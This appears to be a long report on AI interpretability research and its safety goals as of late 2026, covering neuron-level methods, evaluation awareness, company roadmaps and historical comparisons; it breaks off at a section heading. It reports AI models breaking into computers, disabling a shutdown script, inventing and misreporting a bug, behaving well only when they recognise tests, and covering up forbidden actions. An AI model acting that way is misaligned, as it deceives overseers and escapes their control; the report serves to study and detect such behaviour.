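Other researchers told MIT Technology Review their objections to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but saw no reason to change his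 overall view of the field much.

Cammarata's colleagues answered part of Potts's objection three weeks later. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations at each step in a newer Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. In a fairly easy test, another model used only that description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and substituted activations that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that the method could have repaired. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

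*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama fires on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", since the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is the Gospel of John. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

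None of this answers Hilton's objection, which concerns how much of the whole model anyone can explain. An anonymous group has since measured one part of that problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and counted how many neurons each must keep for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38 per cent in the smallest model to 22 per cent in the largest. But because the largest model has far more neurons, the number needed for each word or part of a word rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has a clear meaning, the way they work together could be too complicated for anyone to follow. Cammarata considers the importance of combinations of neurons an open question.

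### What the field has and what it lacks

By late 2026 researchers had several ways to read a model's activations, and could often show that a reading was right by changing the activations and seeing the answer change. They had not yet agreed on a basic unit, and the most useful one seems to depend on the task. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that single neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Other researchers doubt that any list of units will be enough. One member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, argued this in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*.

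The larger gap in researchers' understanding is in predicting what networks will do. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied to Goodfire by recalling the 2021 hope of Elhage and colleagues that reverse-engineering networks might help people anticipate safety problems in models that did not yet exist. A description of a neuron summarises the texts on which researchers have seen it fire, so the description may fail on a text unlike any of them.

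Researchers may label a feature correctly and still not know what will happen when they change it. *The Story So Far* describes an investigation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which sometimes tried to break into the computer it was running on to gain more access. Anthropic found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active. Suppressing them made the model behave more aggressively instead of making it safer, probably because it had been using them to recognise and avoid risky actions.

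Potts thinks the field needs better theories. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he compares people who think it can manage without them to structural engineers who say they don't need models of wind shear. Anthropic's work on word directions contains perhaps the nearest thing to a successful theoretical prediction. The prediction is that if a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then training it to say different things when interrupted should also change what it does without interruption.

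The researchers tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5. They took unfinished tasks, added a question asking the model to reflect, and trained it only on answers that drew on ethical principles. They then gave it 27 records of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and asked for a progress report without asking it to reflect. The training lowered the model's average score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 is a full admission and 1 is presenting the invented bug as real. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection, the score rose back to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on those directions.

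In a second test, the model played roles such as a medical consultant with secret instructions to deceive the user. Training reduced its deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the ethical words raised it only to 0.23. The theory had correctly predicted that the model would become more honest in both tests, but it gave no way to calculate by how much or to identify the situations in which the model would still deceive people.

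## The safety goals and deadlines set for interpretability

Interpretability researchers used to work much like other basic scientists. According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the main project of Anthropic's team was a long-term attempt to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components and working out how the components produce behaviour. But in April 2025, company leaders and the United States government began to ask for practical results, sometimes by a stated date, and two leading teams changed what they worked on.

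### Amodei's target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a company goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the long run, he wanted testers to examine the inside of a new model in a checkup that he compared to a brain scan. The checkup would have a high probability of finding any tendency to lie or seek power, and any weakness that let users get around the model's safeguards. Developers would then retrain the model and scan it again, as a doctor prescribes a drug and repeats the scan to see whether it is working.

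Amodei was especially worried about deception. He compared questioning a deceptive model to finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them. He thought the same difficulty explained why nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world use, and why the argument over these risks had become polarised. He also had more ordinary uses for interpretability in mind, such as assessing mortgages, where some lenders cannot use AI because the law requires them to explain their decisions.

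He believed that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how they worked. Yet he bet that a reliable scan for even very advanced AI would arrive within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. This doesn't strictly conflict with the 2027 target, since a tool could detect most problems in 2027 and still fall short of the full scan. But the target fits his forecast for powerful AI much better than his forecast for interpretability.

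The research was also at an early stage. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, it had found about 3 per cent at best. The most practical evidence came from an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But these teams knew there was a fault to find, and developers scanning a new model would not know that.

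Amodei called the situation a race between interpretability and the intelligence of AI models. He thought each advance in interpretability would help developers diagnose some problems, so the race was not all or nothing. He urged rival companies to spend more on the work and encouraged neuroscientists to join it. He also argued that restricting chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of a year or two, and they could use part of that lead to let interpretability catch up. But he opposed a law requiring "brain scans" of AI models, because the methods were so undeveloped that nobody could say what it should require.

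Three months later, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which recommended that DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability, the control of AI systems and their resistance to attack. The plan noted that developers often cannot explain why a language model gave a particular answer, and that this makes AI hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. Amodei had mainly wanted protection against dangerous models, while the government also wanted models it could trust enough to use. The plan set no deadline for interpretability to achieve either goal.

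### DeepMind's turn to practical problems

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, the older aim often called ambitious interpretability. In the pragmatic approach, researchers choose a safety problem that partial understanding might help solve, and measure whether it does.

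The team had two main reasons. First, AI had changed, so researchers could now study worrying behaviour that had once been hypothetical. Second, the team thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people, might arrive fairly soon. Full understanding still seemed far out of reach and would be of little use if it came too late.

The other reason was the team's disappointment with its own research. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged each version mainly by how accurately it rebuilt a model's activations with a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how accurate an autoencoder had to be to be useful. The team learned more when it tested the specific prediction that classifiers built from a few features would perform better on unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly did not.

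Nanda and colleagues recommend proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a goal researchers cannot yet test directly. For example, nobody can test whether a method would catch a future model that secretly works against its developers, because that model does not exist yet. A researcher can instead test whether the method finds a fault that another team has hidden in a current model. A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researcher more confident of reaching the real goal. A badly chosen task can reward the wrong thing. For instance, a lie detector that picks up only open admissions of lying can score perfectly on a test full of such admissions and still miss a model that lies carefully.

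They also advise researchers to try simple methods first, even if these involve no interpretability. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was working through a series of maths problems when it learned that asking for the next one would trigger its shutdown. It could disable the script that controlled the shutdown, and sometimes did so even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation.

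The researchers found a harmless explanation for the model's behavior without examining its activations. They began by reading its written reasoning. The model seemed confused because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied every time.

### The test that Claude recognised

The team's main example of useful interpretability came from Anthropic, and Nanda opened a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with it. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour, which goes against the developers' intentions, had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action available. Its perfect score was therefore weak evidence of how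 it would behave when it did not think it was being tested.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with the problem by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations or subtracting one. A common way to find the direction for a concept is to collect some texts that involve the concept and similar texts that don't, and compare the model's average activations on each group:

v = (average with the concept) − (average without it)

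While the model is working, researchers then replace its activations h with

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. Suppose that a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) when the text is obviously a test and (1, 1) when it is not. The direction v is then (2, 0). If the model reads a new test and its activations are (3, 4), subtracting v once gives (1, 4). The first number is now what it would typically be outside a test, and the second, which may represent something else, has not changed.

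When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, Sonnet 4.5 behaved in misaligned ways about 8 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that the original score of zero was misleading. It also shows that researchers can get useful safety information from a model without understanding most of what happens inside it. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this method, which is much simpler.

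Alignment tests usually put models in situations that tempt them to do something wrong, so the 8 per cent figure does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Even within the tests, the true rate could be higher, because steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness. It could also be lower, because directions in a real model overlap more than they do in the example, and subtracting one may weaken something else, such as caution about causing harm. Anthropic saw a related problem in Claude Mythos Preview, which behaved more aggressively when researchers suppressed features for security risks. Researchers can test for general disruption by subtracting random directions of the same size. If the rate of misbehaviour stays near zero, general disruption is a less likely explanation for the 8 per cent.

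Lindsey's team also knew which concept to look for. The brain scan that Amodei described would have to find problems that nobody had thought of, and Anthropic has since developed a tool that comes closer to doing this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe the model's activations in words, and a second copy to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain a good deal of information about the activations.

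Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used this tool and found cases in which the model recognised that it was being tested but did not say so. The tool's training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so they checked these findings with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents with the tool did better than those without it.

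Evaluation awareness remains a problem for Anthropic's safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. An interpretability tool that worked as a reliable brain scan of the model would largely settle how common it is.

### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, thinks ambitious interpretability, the attempt to understand models fully, is still viable. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values as it runs, where each attempt gives a small and possibly misleading clue. He likens full understanding to using a debugger, which lets the programmer stop the program and inspect its state, and often shows at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao expects full understanding to be most useful when two explanations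 predict the same outward behaviour, for example that a model shares its developers' aims or that it is only pretending to.

Gao's other main argument is that future AI will probably be very different from today's, and developers who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. In the evaluation-awareness case, for example, subtracting a direction worked on Sonnet 4.5, but nobody can calculate from that result whether it will work on a later model that represents tests differently. Gao says that many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

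Gao also argues that ambitious research does have a good measure of progress. Researchers can use tests like Goodfire's, which replaced a model's real activations with predicted ones. According to Gao, every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use easier ones. These tests can show whether the field is advancing, though the zero scores suggest it still has far to go. He hopes that researchers will eventually explain a model like GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, and apply what they learn to its successors, but he admits that full understanding might not be possible.

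One critic replied that it almost certainly isn't. A model absorbs more detail about the world than any person could keep in mind. To answer even one question about the model with certainty, researchers would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. This is difficult in practice because other parts sometimes compensate when researchers switch one off. If Gao would accept explanations that are merely more reliable than today's, the critic saw little reason to call the programme ambitious. The critic still wanted the work to continue because it seemed especially likely to produce new tools.

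Cammarata has since argued that most neurons are already understandable. He thinks researchers can study networks directly and use AI agents to test explanations on a large scale. If he is right, full understanding could come sooner than DeepMind's team expected, although most of his evidence is about single neurons.

### Whether breakthroughs can be planned

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to how Nanda and colleagues chose their projects. They ask how a project will help make AI safe, and prefer work that could be useful within about ten years. Ngo thinks this kind of reasoning steers people away from important science, which often begins with open-ended curiosity. He argues that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the greatest breakthroughs will change the world, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before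 they had invented their theories.

Ngo complained more broadly that many safety researchers no longer hoped to solve the problem of misaligned AI and looked only for small reductions in risk. He said his criticism applied more to other work than to DeepMind's, and that he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than much of that other work.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, answered that some people do believe small improvements can greatly reduce the risk. He thinks the vast majority of progress in the world happens this way. Another participant pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that made safety research necessary. Ngo replied that the early researchers had been trying to understand intelligence, and that the field set that aim aside when it began to pursue better scores with ever larger networks.

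Ngo and Shah could both be right, because Ngo was talking about the most important discoveries and Shah about progress as a whole. Neither claim shows how a laboratory should divide its staff. Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, and there is no record of all the curious people whose questions led nowhere. To judge how likely curiosity is to lead to a discovery, one would need to know how many people followed it and how long they took. If dangerous AI is decades away, researchers have time to fail often before a breakthrough, but if it is two or three years away, they may have to rely on methods that already partly work.

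Nanda and colleagues concede much of Ngo's argument. They agree that some of the field should pursue basic science, but disagree among themselves about how much. They think too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it, so the next person to join the field should probably do something more practical. They encourage exploration but suggest limiting it to a few weeks at first, then trying to use the findings on a measurable task.

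Nanda and colleagues' best example, Lindsey's team, does not entirely fit this advice. They describe the team as following its curiosity, using whatever methods seem promising, until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful during the research. Nanda and colleagues consider his team unusually successful and doubt that most researchers could safely give themselves the same freedom.

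Some critics thought DeepMind's change of direction was overdue. Dan Hendrycks, who had called the search for a full explanation misguided, welcomed the announcement but said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems because he doubted it would work.

### A goal with a deadline in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic set a more immediate target in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a public plan with dated safety goals. By 1 October, its alignment assessments, which examine a model's behaviour before a major release, were to use interpretability to learn something the company could not learn from behaviour alone. Anthropic says in the plan that it publishes such goals partly to force its departments to coordinate.

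Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows what became of this goal and of another one set on the same day. The second goal was to build an automatic system for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards:

| | Finding jailbreaks automatically | Interpretability in alignment assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 1 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 |
| Anthropic's confidence | Moderate | Moderate |
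| Test of success | Match or beat everyone in its public reward scheme for finding jailbreaks | Provide "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" |
| Outcome | Completed on 6 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October 2026 |

The jailbreak team could show that it had succeeded. It compared its system with the best human entry on eight questions and three versions of the safeguards, and the system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other.

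The result for interpretability is harder to judge. Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and evidence from it appeared in all recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models. This is real progress, and the work on evaluation awareness suggests that at least some of the evidence showed more than behaviour alone could. But Anthropic did not say how much interpretability had added overall, and the goal had never specified how much would be enough. The company also admitted that it had tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than intended.

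Anthropic warned in February that applying interpretability to a new model might take longer than the time available before the model's release. In October it retired the whole alignment goal, saying it needed to think about which goals were most effective, and did not set a new date for interpretability. Its goals for security and for preventing misuse still have deadlines in 2027. The company thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027.

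*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes another way to gain time. It calls on companies and governments to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the progress of AI was too powerful to stop, and he still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He says that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. If governments adopted his proposals, interpretability researchers would have longer to catch up, but they would still have to work out how to solve their problems.

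### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey confirmed that Anthropic's interpretability team had increasingly favoured research over the previous year that was likely to help AI safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Counted from that date, 6 to 18 months means June 2027 to June 2028.

One reason for the change is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to supervise it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of trouble. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of a model's reasoning happens only in its activations, developers will need tools that read them directly.

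The team also has more incidents to investigate, in which Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was responding to when it acted, and whether it recognised that it was breaking a rule. They have a specific event to explain, as the researchers did with Sonnet 4.5, so they can make progress without explaining the whole network.

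Amodei's target was always the practical one of detecting most model problems. Monitoring and investigation both serve that purpose, so the new priorities are not necessarily a retreat from it. Lindsey's team has departed more from the method Amodei described in 2025, when he expected researchers to map a model's features and then find millions of circuits automatically.

Anthropic is keeping some basic research on how models think and how they generalise, meaning how training in some situations affects behaviour in others. Lindsey gives this work a practical purpose also, since the company wants to predict how future training will change a model's alignment. The experiment in which ethical reflection made Claude Haiku 4.5 more honest was an early attempt at this.

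## How interpretability compares with cancer research, the Manhattan Project and Apollo

People in AI safety have compared their problem with rocketry for about a decade, usually to argue that it needs more theory. An early example is *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. It divides a Moon mission into safe engineering, choosing a landing site, and finding a path that ends there. The path stands for alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend.

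Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, turned the comparison into a dialogue in 2018. Its two characters live in a world where engineers fly aircraft but have no calculus or theory of gravity. Alfonso assumes that a pilot can point a rocket at the Moon and correct its course on the way. Beth replies that nobody can plot any path to the Moon, so her institute is studying how to fire a cannonball all the way round a perfectly spherical, airless Earth. She doesn't expect anyone to travel by cannon, but she finds it alarming that nobody can solve the cannonball problem, because anyone who could aim a rocket at the Moon would find it easy.

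Yudkowsky makes the same argument Spiegelman made in 1971, but adds a research programme. He was defending mathematical work on alignment in general, not interpretability. Some readers objected that engineers can test and simulate a rocket far more safely than a superintelligent AI. That difference makes theory more valuable, because AI researchers have fewer safe trials to use in its place.

In 2024 another writer on AI safety suggested that Apollo might have received so much money because landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The writer suspected that AI companies likewise support interpretability because it will help them build more capable models. Critics answered that Apollo spent about as much on spacecraft, which are of little use in a missile, as on launch vehicles. One of them also doubted that interpretability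 had yet led to any major advance in capability that would not have happened anyway.

In 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, in which the government would bring the leading companies together to share their plans and agree on safety measures. Like Benno Schmidt's defence of the cancer bill in 1971, his comparison is about how the work is organised, and it leaves open whether the science is ready.

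Chris Potts of Stanford makes the most hopeful comparisons. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things because people built them, and that biologists are not discouraged by their task. He adds that theoretical physics seemed irrelevant until the atomic bomb, and number theory until modern encryption. These examples show that a neglected field can suddenly matter, but he chose them knowing how they turned out.

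None of these writers compared interpretability with the virus programme of 1964, the leukaemia drugs or the fall in smoking, as this report does below, or judged it by the report's four tests.

### Four tests of readiness

Research on earlier missions suggests four things to look for before a mission starts:

| Test | Atomic bomb, 1942 | Apollo, 1961 | Cancer, 1971 | Interpretability, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
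| Governing theory | Nuclear physics | Newton's laws, but no theory of combustion instability | None | None |
| Standard technical core | Methods of nuclear measurement | Working rockets | Surgery, radiotherapy and drug screening | Shared tools, but no agreed basic unit |
| Undisputed measure of success | An explosion | A crew's safe return | Deaths, but only after years | Only for behaviour that testers can already recognise |
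| Fixed target | Yes | Yes | Partly, since tumours become resistant | No |

### A governing theory

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a "strange science" because researchers know everything about a network at one level of description and very little at others. They use three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. For a cash register, these are the purpose of the calculation (finding the total), the procedure (adding each column and carrying) and the parts that perform it (gears or chips). Researchers know the lowest level of a neural network exactly, since it consists of multiplications by known weights, but they usually don't know the procedure.

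In 1971 cancer biologists lacked basic facts, such as which genes cause cancer, and a single experiment could supply one. Interpretability researchers have the facts but need a way to compress them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat an explanation as a short description that lets a person reproduce many observations or predict new ones. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a table of a pendulum's positions over an hour, which might fill many pages.

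Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish explanations that give the same answers as a network from those that follow the same steps. Suppose two pupils both say that 6 × 7 is 42, one by adding six sevens and the other from memory. If they are then asked for 13 × 17, only the first can work it out. An explanation that only matched their answers to 6 × 7 would not have predicted this difference. They therefore call an explanation faithful to the extent that each of its steps matches the network's activations at the corresponding layer.

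This standard gives researchers a goal, but nobody knows whether they can reach it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the field depends on the conjecture that people can understand the procedures networks use to handle unfamiliar cases. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that the task is intractable if it is false. The planners of the virus programme relied on a similar assumption, which proved correct for only one rare leukaemia. Researchers have likewise explained how models choose between "do" and "does", which shows that people can understand some of a network's procedures, but not whether they can understand the rest.

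Physicists on the Manhattan Project knew from theory which numbers they were missing and how each would affect the bomb. Interpretability researchers have no formula that connects the share of a network they can explain with the chance that it will behave safely. If they could explain 90 per cent of a model, they would not know whether they had nearly finished or whether the remaining 10 per cent contained everything dangerous.

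### A standard technical core

Interpretability researchers share many tools. Most teams read activations, change some of them and see how the output changes, often in the same openly available models. But they disagree about which method to improve. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in 2025, while Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced another variety in June, and other Anthropic researchers have gone back to single neurons. Anthropic asked readers to treat such updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, not a mature paper.

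Cancer researchers had a standard procedure for testing drugs on mice long before they agreed on how cancer worked. Interpretability's nearest equivalent is an exercise in which one team hides a fault in a model and other teams look for it. The teams can use any method, whether it relies on neurons, autoencoders or probes, so researchers can improve their tools without first agreeing on what a network's basic unit is.

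A standard test can also mislead a field. The National Cancer Institute might have missed paclitaxel if it had kept testing drugs only on its original mouse leukaemia. If interpretability researchers judged every tool by how well it finds planted faults, they might likewise discard one that is better at finding faults that arise naturally.

### An undisputed measure of success

Researchers can measure success fairly well if they know what they are looking for and have examples of it. It is much harder to judge whether a company would notice a kind of misalignment that nobody has seen before. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through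 misalignment as of July 2026.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

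Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but their reasoning matters more. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, the case for safety weakens with each more capable release, and developers will need other evidence. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had already raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

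Tests also stop being useful once models get nearly every question right, because developers can't use them to tell a capable model from a much more capable one. This had happened to most of Anthropic's tests of whether models could do research by themselves, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition. Anthropic therefore based its judgement on a survey of 16 staff, and METR did not think the company had adequately supported its conclusion.

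Critics of the cancer programme argued about which death rate to use, but they agreed that deaths mattered. There is no comparable figure for hidden misalignment, because a model that hides its aims perfectly will have the same record as one with no hidden aims until something goes wrong.

### A fixed target

Surveyor 1 showed in 1966 that the Moon's surface would support a lander, and this was still true when astronauts arrived three years later. Interpretability researchers cannot count on their results lasting like this, because each new model has different weights and they have to check whether a probe or a list of features still works. In its August risk report, Anthropic says its assessment is limited by the possibility that abilities and tendencies will change suddenly with scale.

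The search can also change its target, just as a leukaemia drug changes a patient's bone marrow by killing every cell except the resistant ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden fault and that a scan finds 95 of them. If developers discard those 95, only 5 of the remaining 905 are faulty. If they instead retrain the 95 until the scan finds nothing, some may lose the fault while others learn to represent it in a way the scan misses. If a fifth of the 95 do the latter, those 19 and the 5 missed at first make 24 faulty models that the scan can't find. Amodei's plan to scan a model, retrain it and scan it again would therefore need a second, independent check.

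### How neural networks differ from tumours

In other respects, interpretability has large advantages over the cancer research of 1971. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that its researchers can observe every activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene at any point in the network. If a researcher gives two identical copies of a model the same text and changes one activation in one copy, that change must have caused any difference in the output. The experiment may take seconds. Cancer researchers could not always tell whether an injection had made a monkey ill, and their experiments on monkeys could take years.

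Only a few people have this access to the most capable models. The companies keep the weights secret, so outside scientists mostly study smaller or older models, whereas a cancer specialist in another city could ask for a tissue sample.

Potts calls neural networks closed systems. That is true of the network itself but not of an agent, which is a model that can use tools and act on other computers. An agent's behavior depends partly on websites, files and other agents. Investigators may not be able to restore all of these to their earlier state, and in that case they can't repeat the experiment exactly.

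### AI agents as researchers

Unlike cancer researchers, interpretability researchers can use what they study to help with the research, because most of their experiments consist of writing and running code. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI described in September how it was using AI to speed up its own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic, including that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks. Amodei replied that this was ordinary business.

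Interpretability may gain less from AI agents than other AI research does, because agents help most when they can check whether they have succeeded. They can easily test whether editing an activation changes a model's answer, but they have no test for whether they have found the right unit of analysis.

The same agents also speed up the development of the models that interpretability is trying to understand. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Using figures from the private version of the company's report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Outsiders cannot easily check such estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most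 informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

AI agents help interpretability catch up only if they speed it up more than they speed up model development. If a reliable scan for hidden aims needs eight more years of work at the present pace, and a company releases a new generation of models every six months, 16 generations will appear before the scan is ready. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of work, the scan takes four years and a generation takes three months, so the number is still 16. If AI doubles the speed of model development but makes interpretability only 30 per cent faster, the number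 rises to about 25.

### A deadline that researchers do not control

Kennedy chose Apollo's deadline, and the cancer campaigners took theirs from a national anniversary. The atomic bomb's deadline depended on events, because the bomb had to be ready before the war ended to help the war effort. Interpretability's deadline is most like the bomb's. Researchers need results before companies build models too capable for other safety methods to handle, and nobody knows when that will be.

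Some people think it is already close. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's own alignment work, wrote in September 2026 that alignment auditing was "starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would take new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*).

Companies can push back this deadline by slowing AI development, even if their interpretability researchers can't move it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI slowed its most advanced training while it improved security. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

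But competition discourages companies from waiting. Calvin has also criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei replied, according to Mowshowitz's summary, that the change was necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argued that Anthropic has much more influence on the industry's safety standards if its models are among the best.

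### Three goals, in order of readiness

"Interpretability for safety" covers goals that differ as much as reducing smoking and curing pancreatic cancer. Three of them, from most to least ready, have these closest precedents:

| Goal | Closest precedent | What researchers already have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect one known behaviour | Smoking prevention | Labelled examples and working probes | Assurance that a probe will work on the next model |
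| Explain an incident | Leukaemia drugs | A specific event and quick experiments | A clear sign that the explanation is right |
| Certify that a model has no hidden aims | The virus programme | Partial evidence from several methods | A theory of what a hidden aim looks like inside a network |

None of the three closely resembles Apollo as a whole, although the first has something in common with the repair of its engines.

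#### Detecting a known behaviour

For example, researchers can train a probe on labelled requests to detect those that ask for help with a cyberattack. They don't need a theory of the mechanism to do this, just as epidemiologists didn't need one to compare smokers with non-smokers. An imperfect probe can still be useful. Suppose that 1,000 out of 10 million conversations contain such requests, and that a probe catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will flag about 10,900 conversations, of which 900 are real cases. With so many false alarms, a flag is a poor basis for punishing a user, but reviewers can read 10,900 conversations much more easily than 10 million.

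The best objection to this comparison is that the link between smoking and lung cancer stayed the same after epidemiologists found it, while the link a probe relies on can change. People who want help with a cyberattack can rephrase their requests until one gets past the probe, and further training can change the activations that the probe reads. A link found in one model may also be absent from the next.

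Researchers can partly answer this objection by attacking the probe and measuring how often it fails, much as Apollo's engineers set off small bombs inside the F-1 engine. The engines they tested closely matched the ones that flew, but a new model can differ more from earlier ones, so researchers would have to repeat their tests for each new model.

#### Explaining an incident

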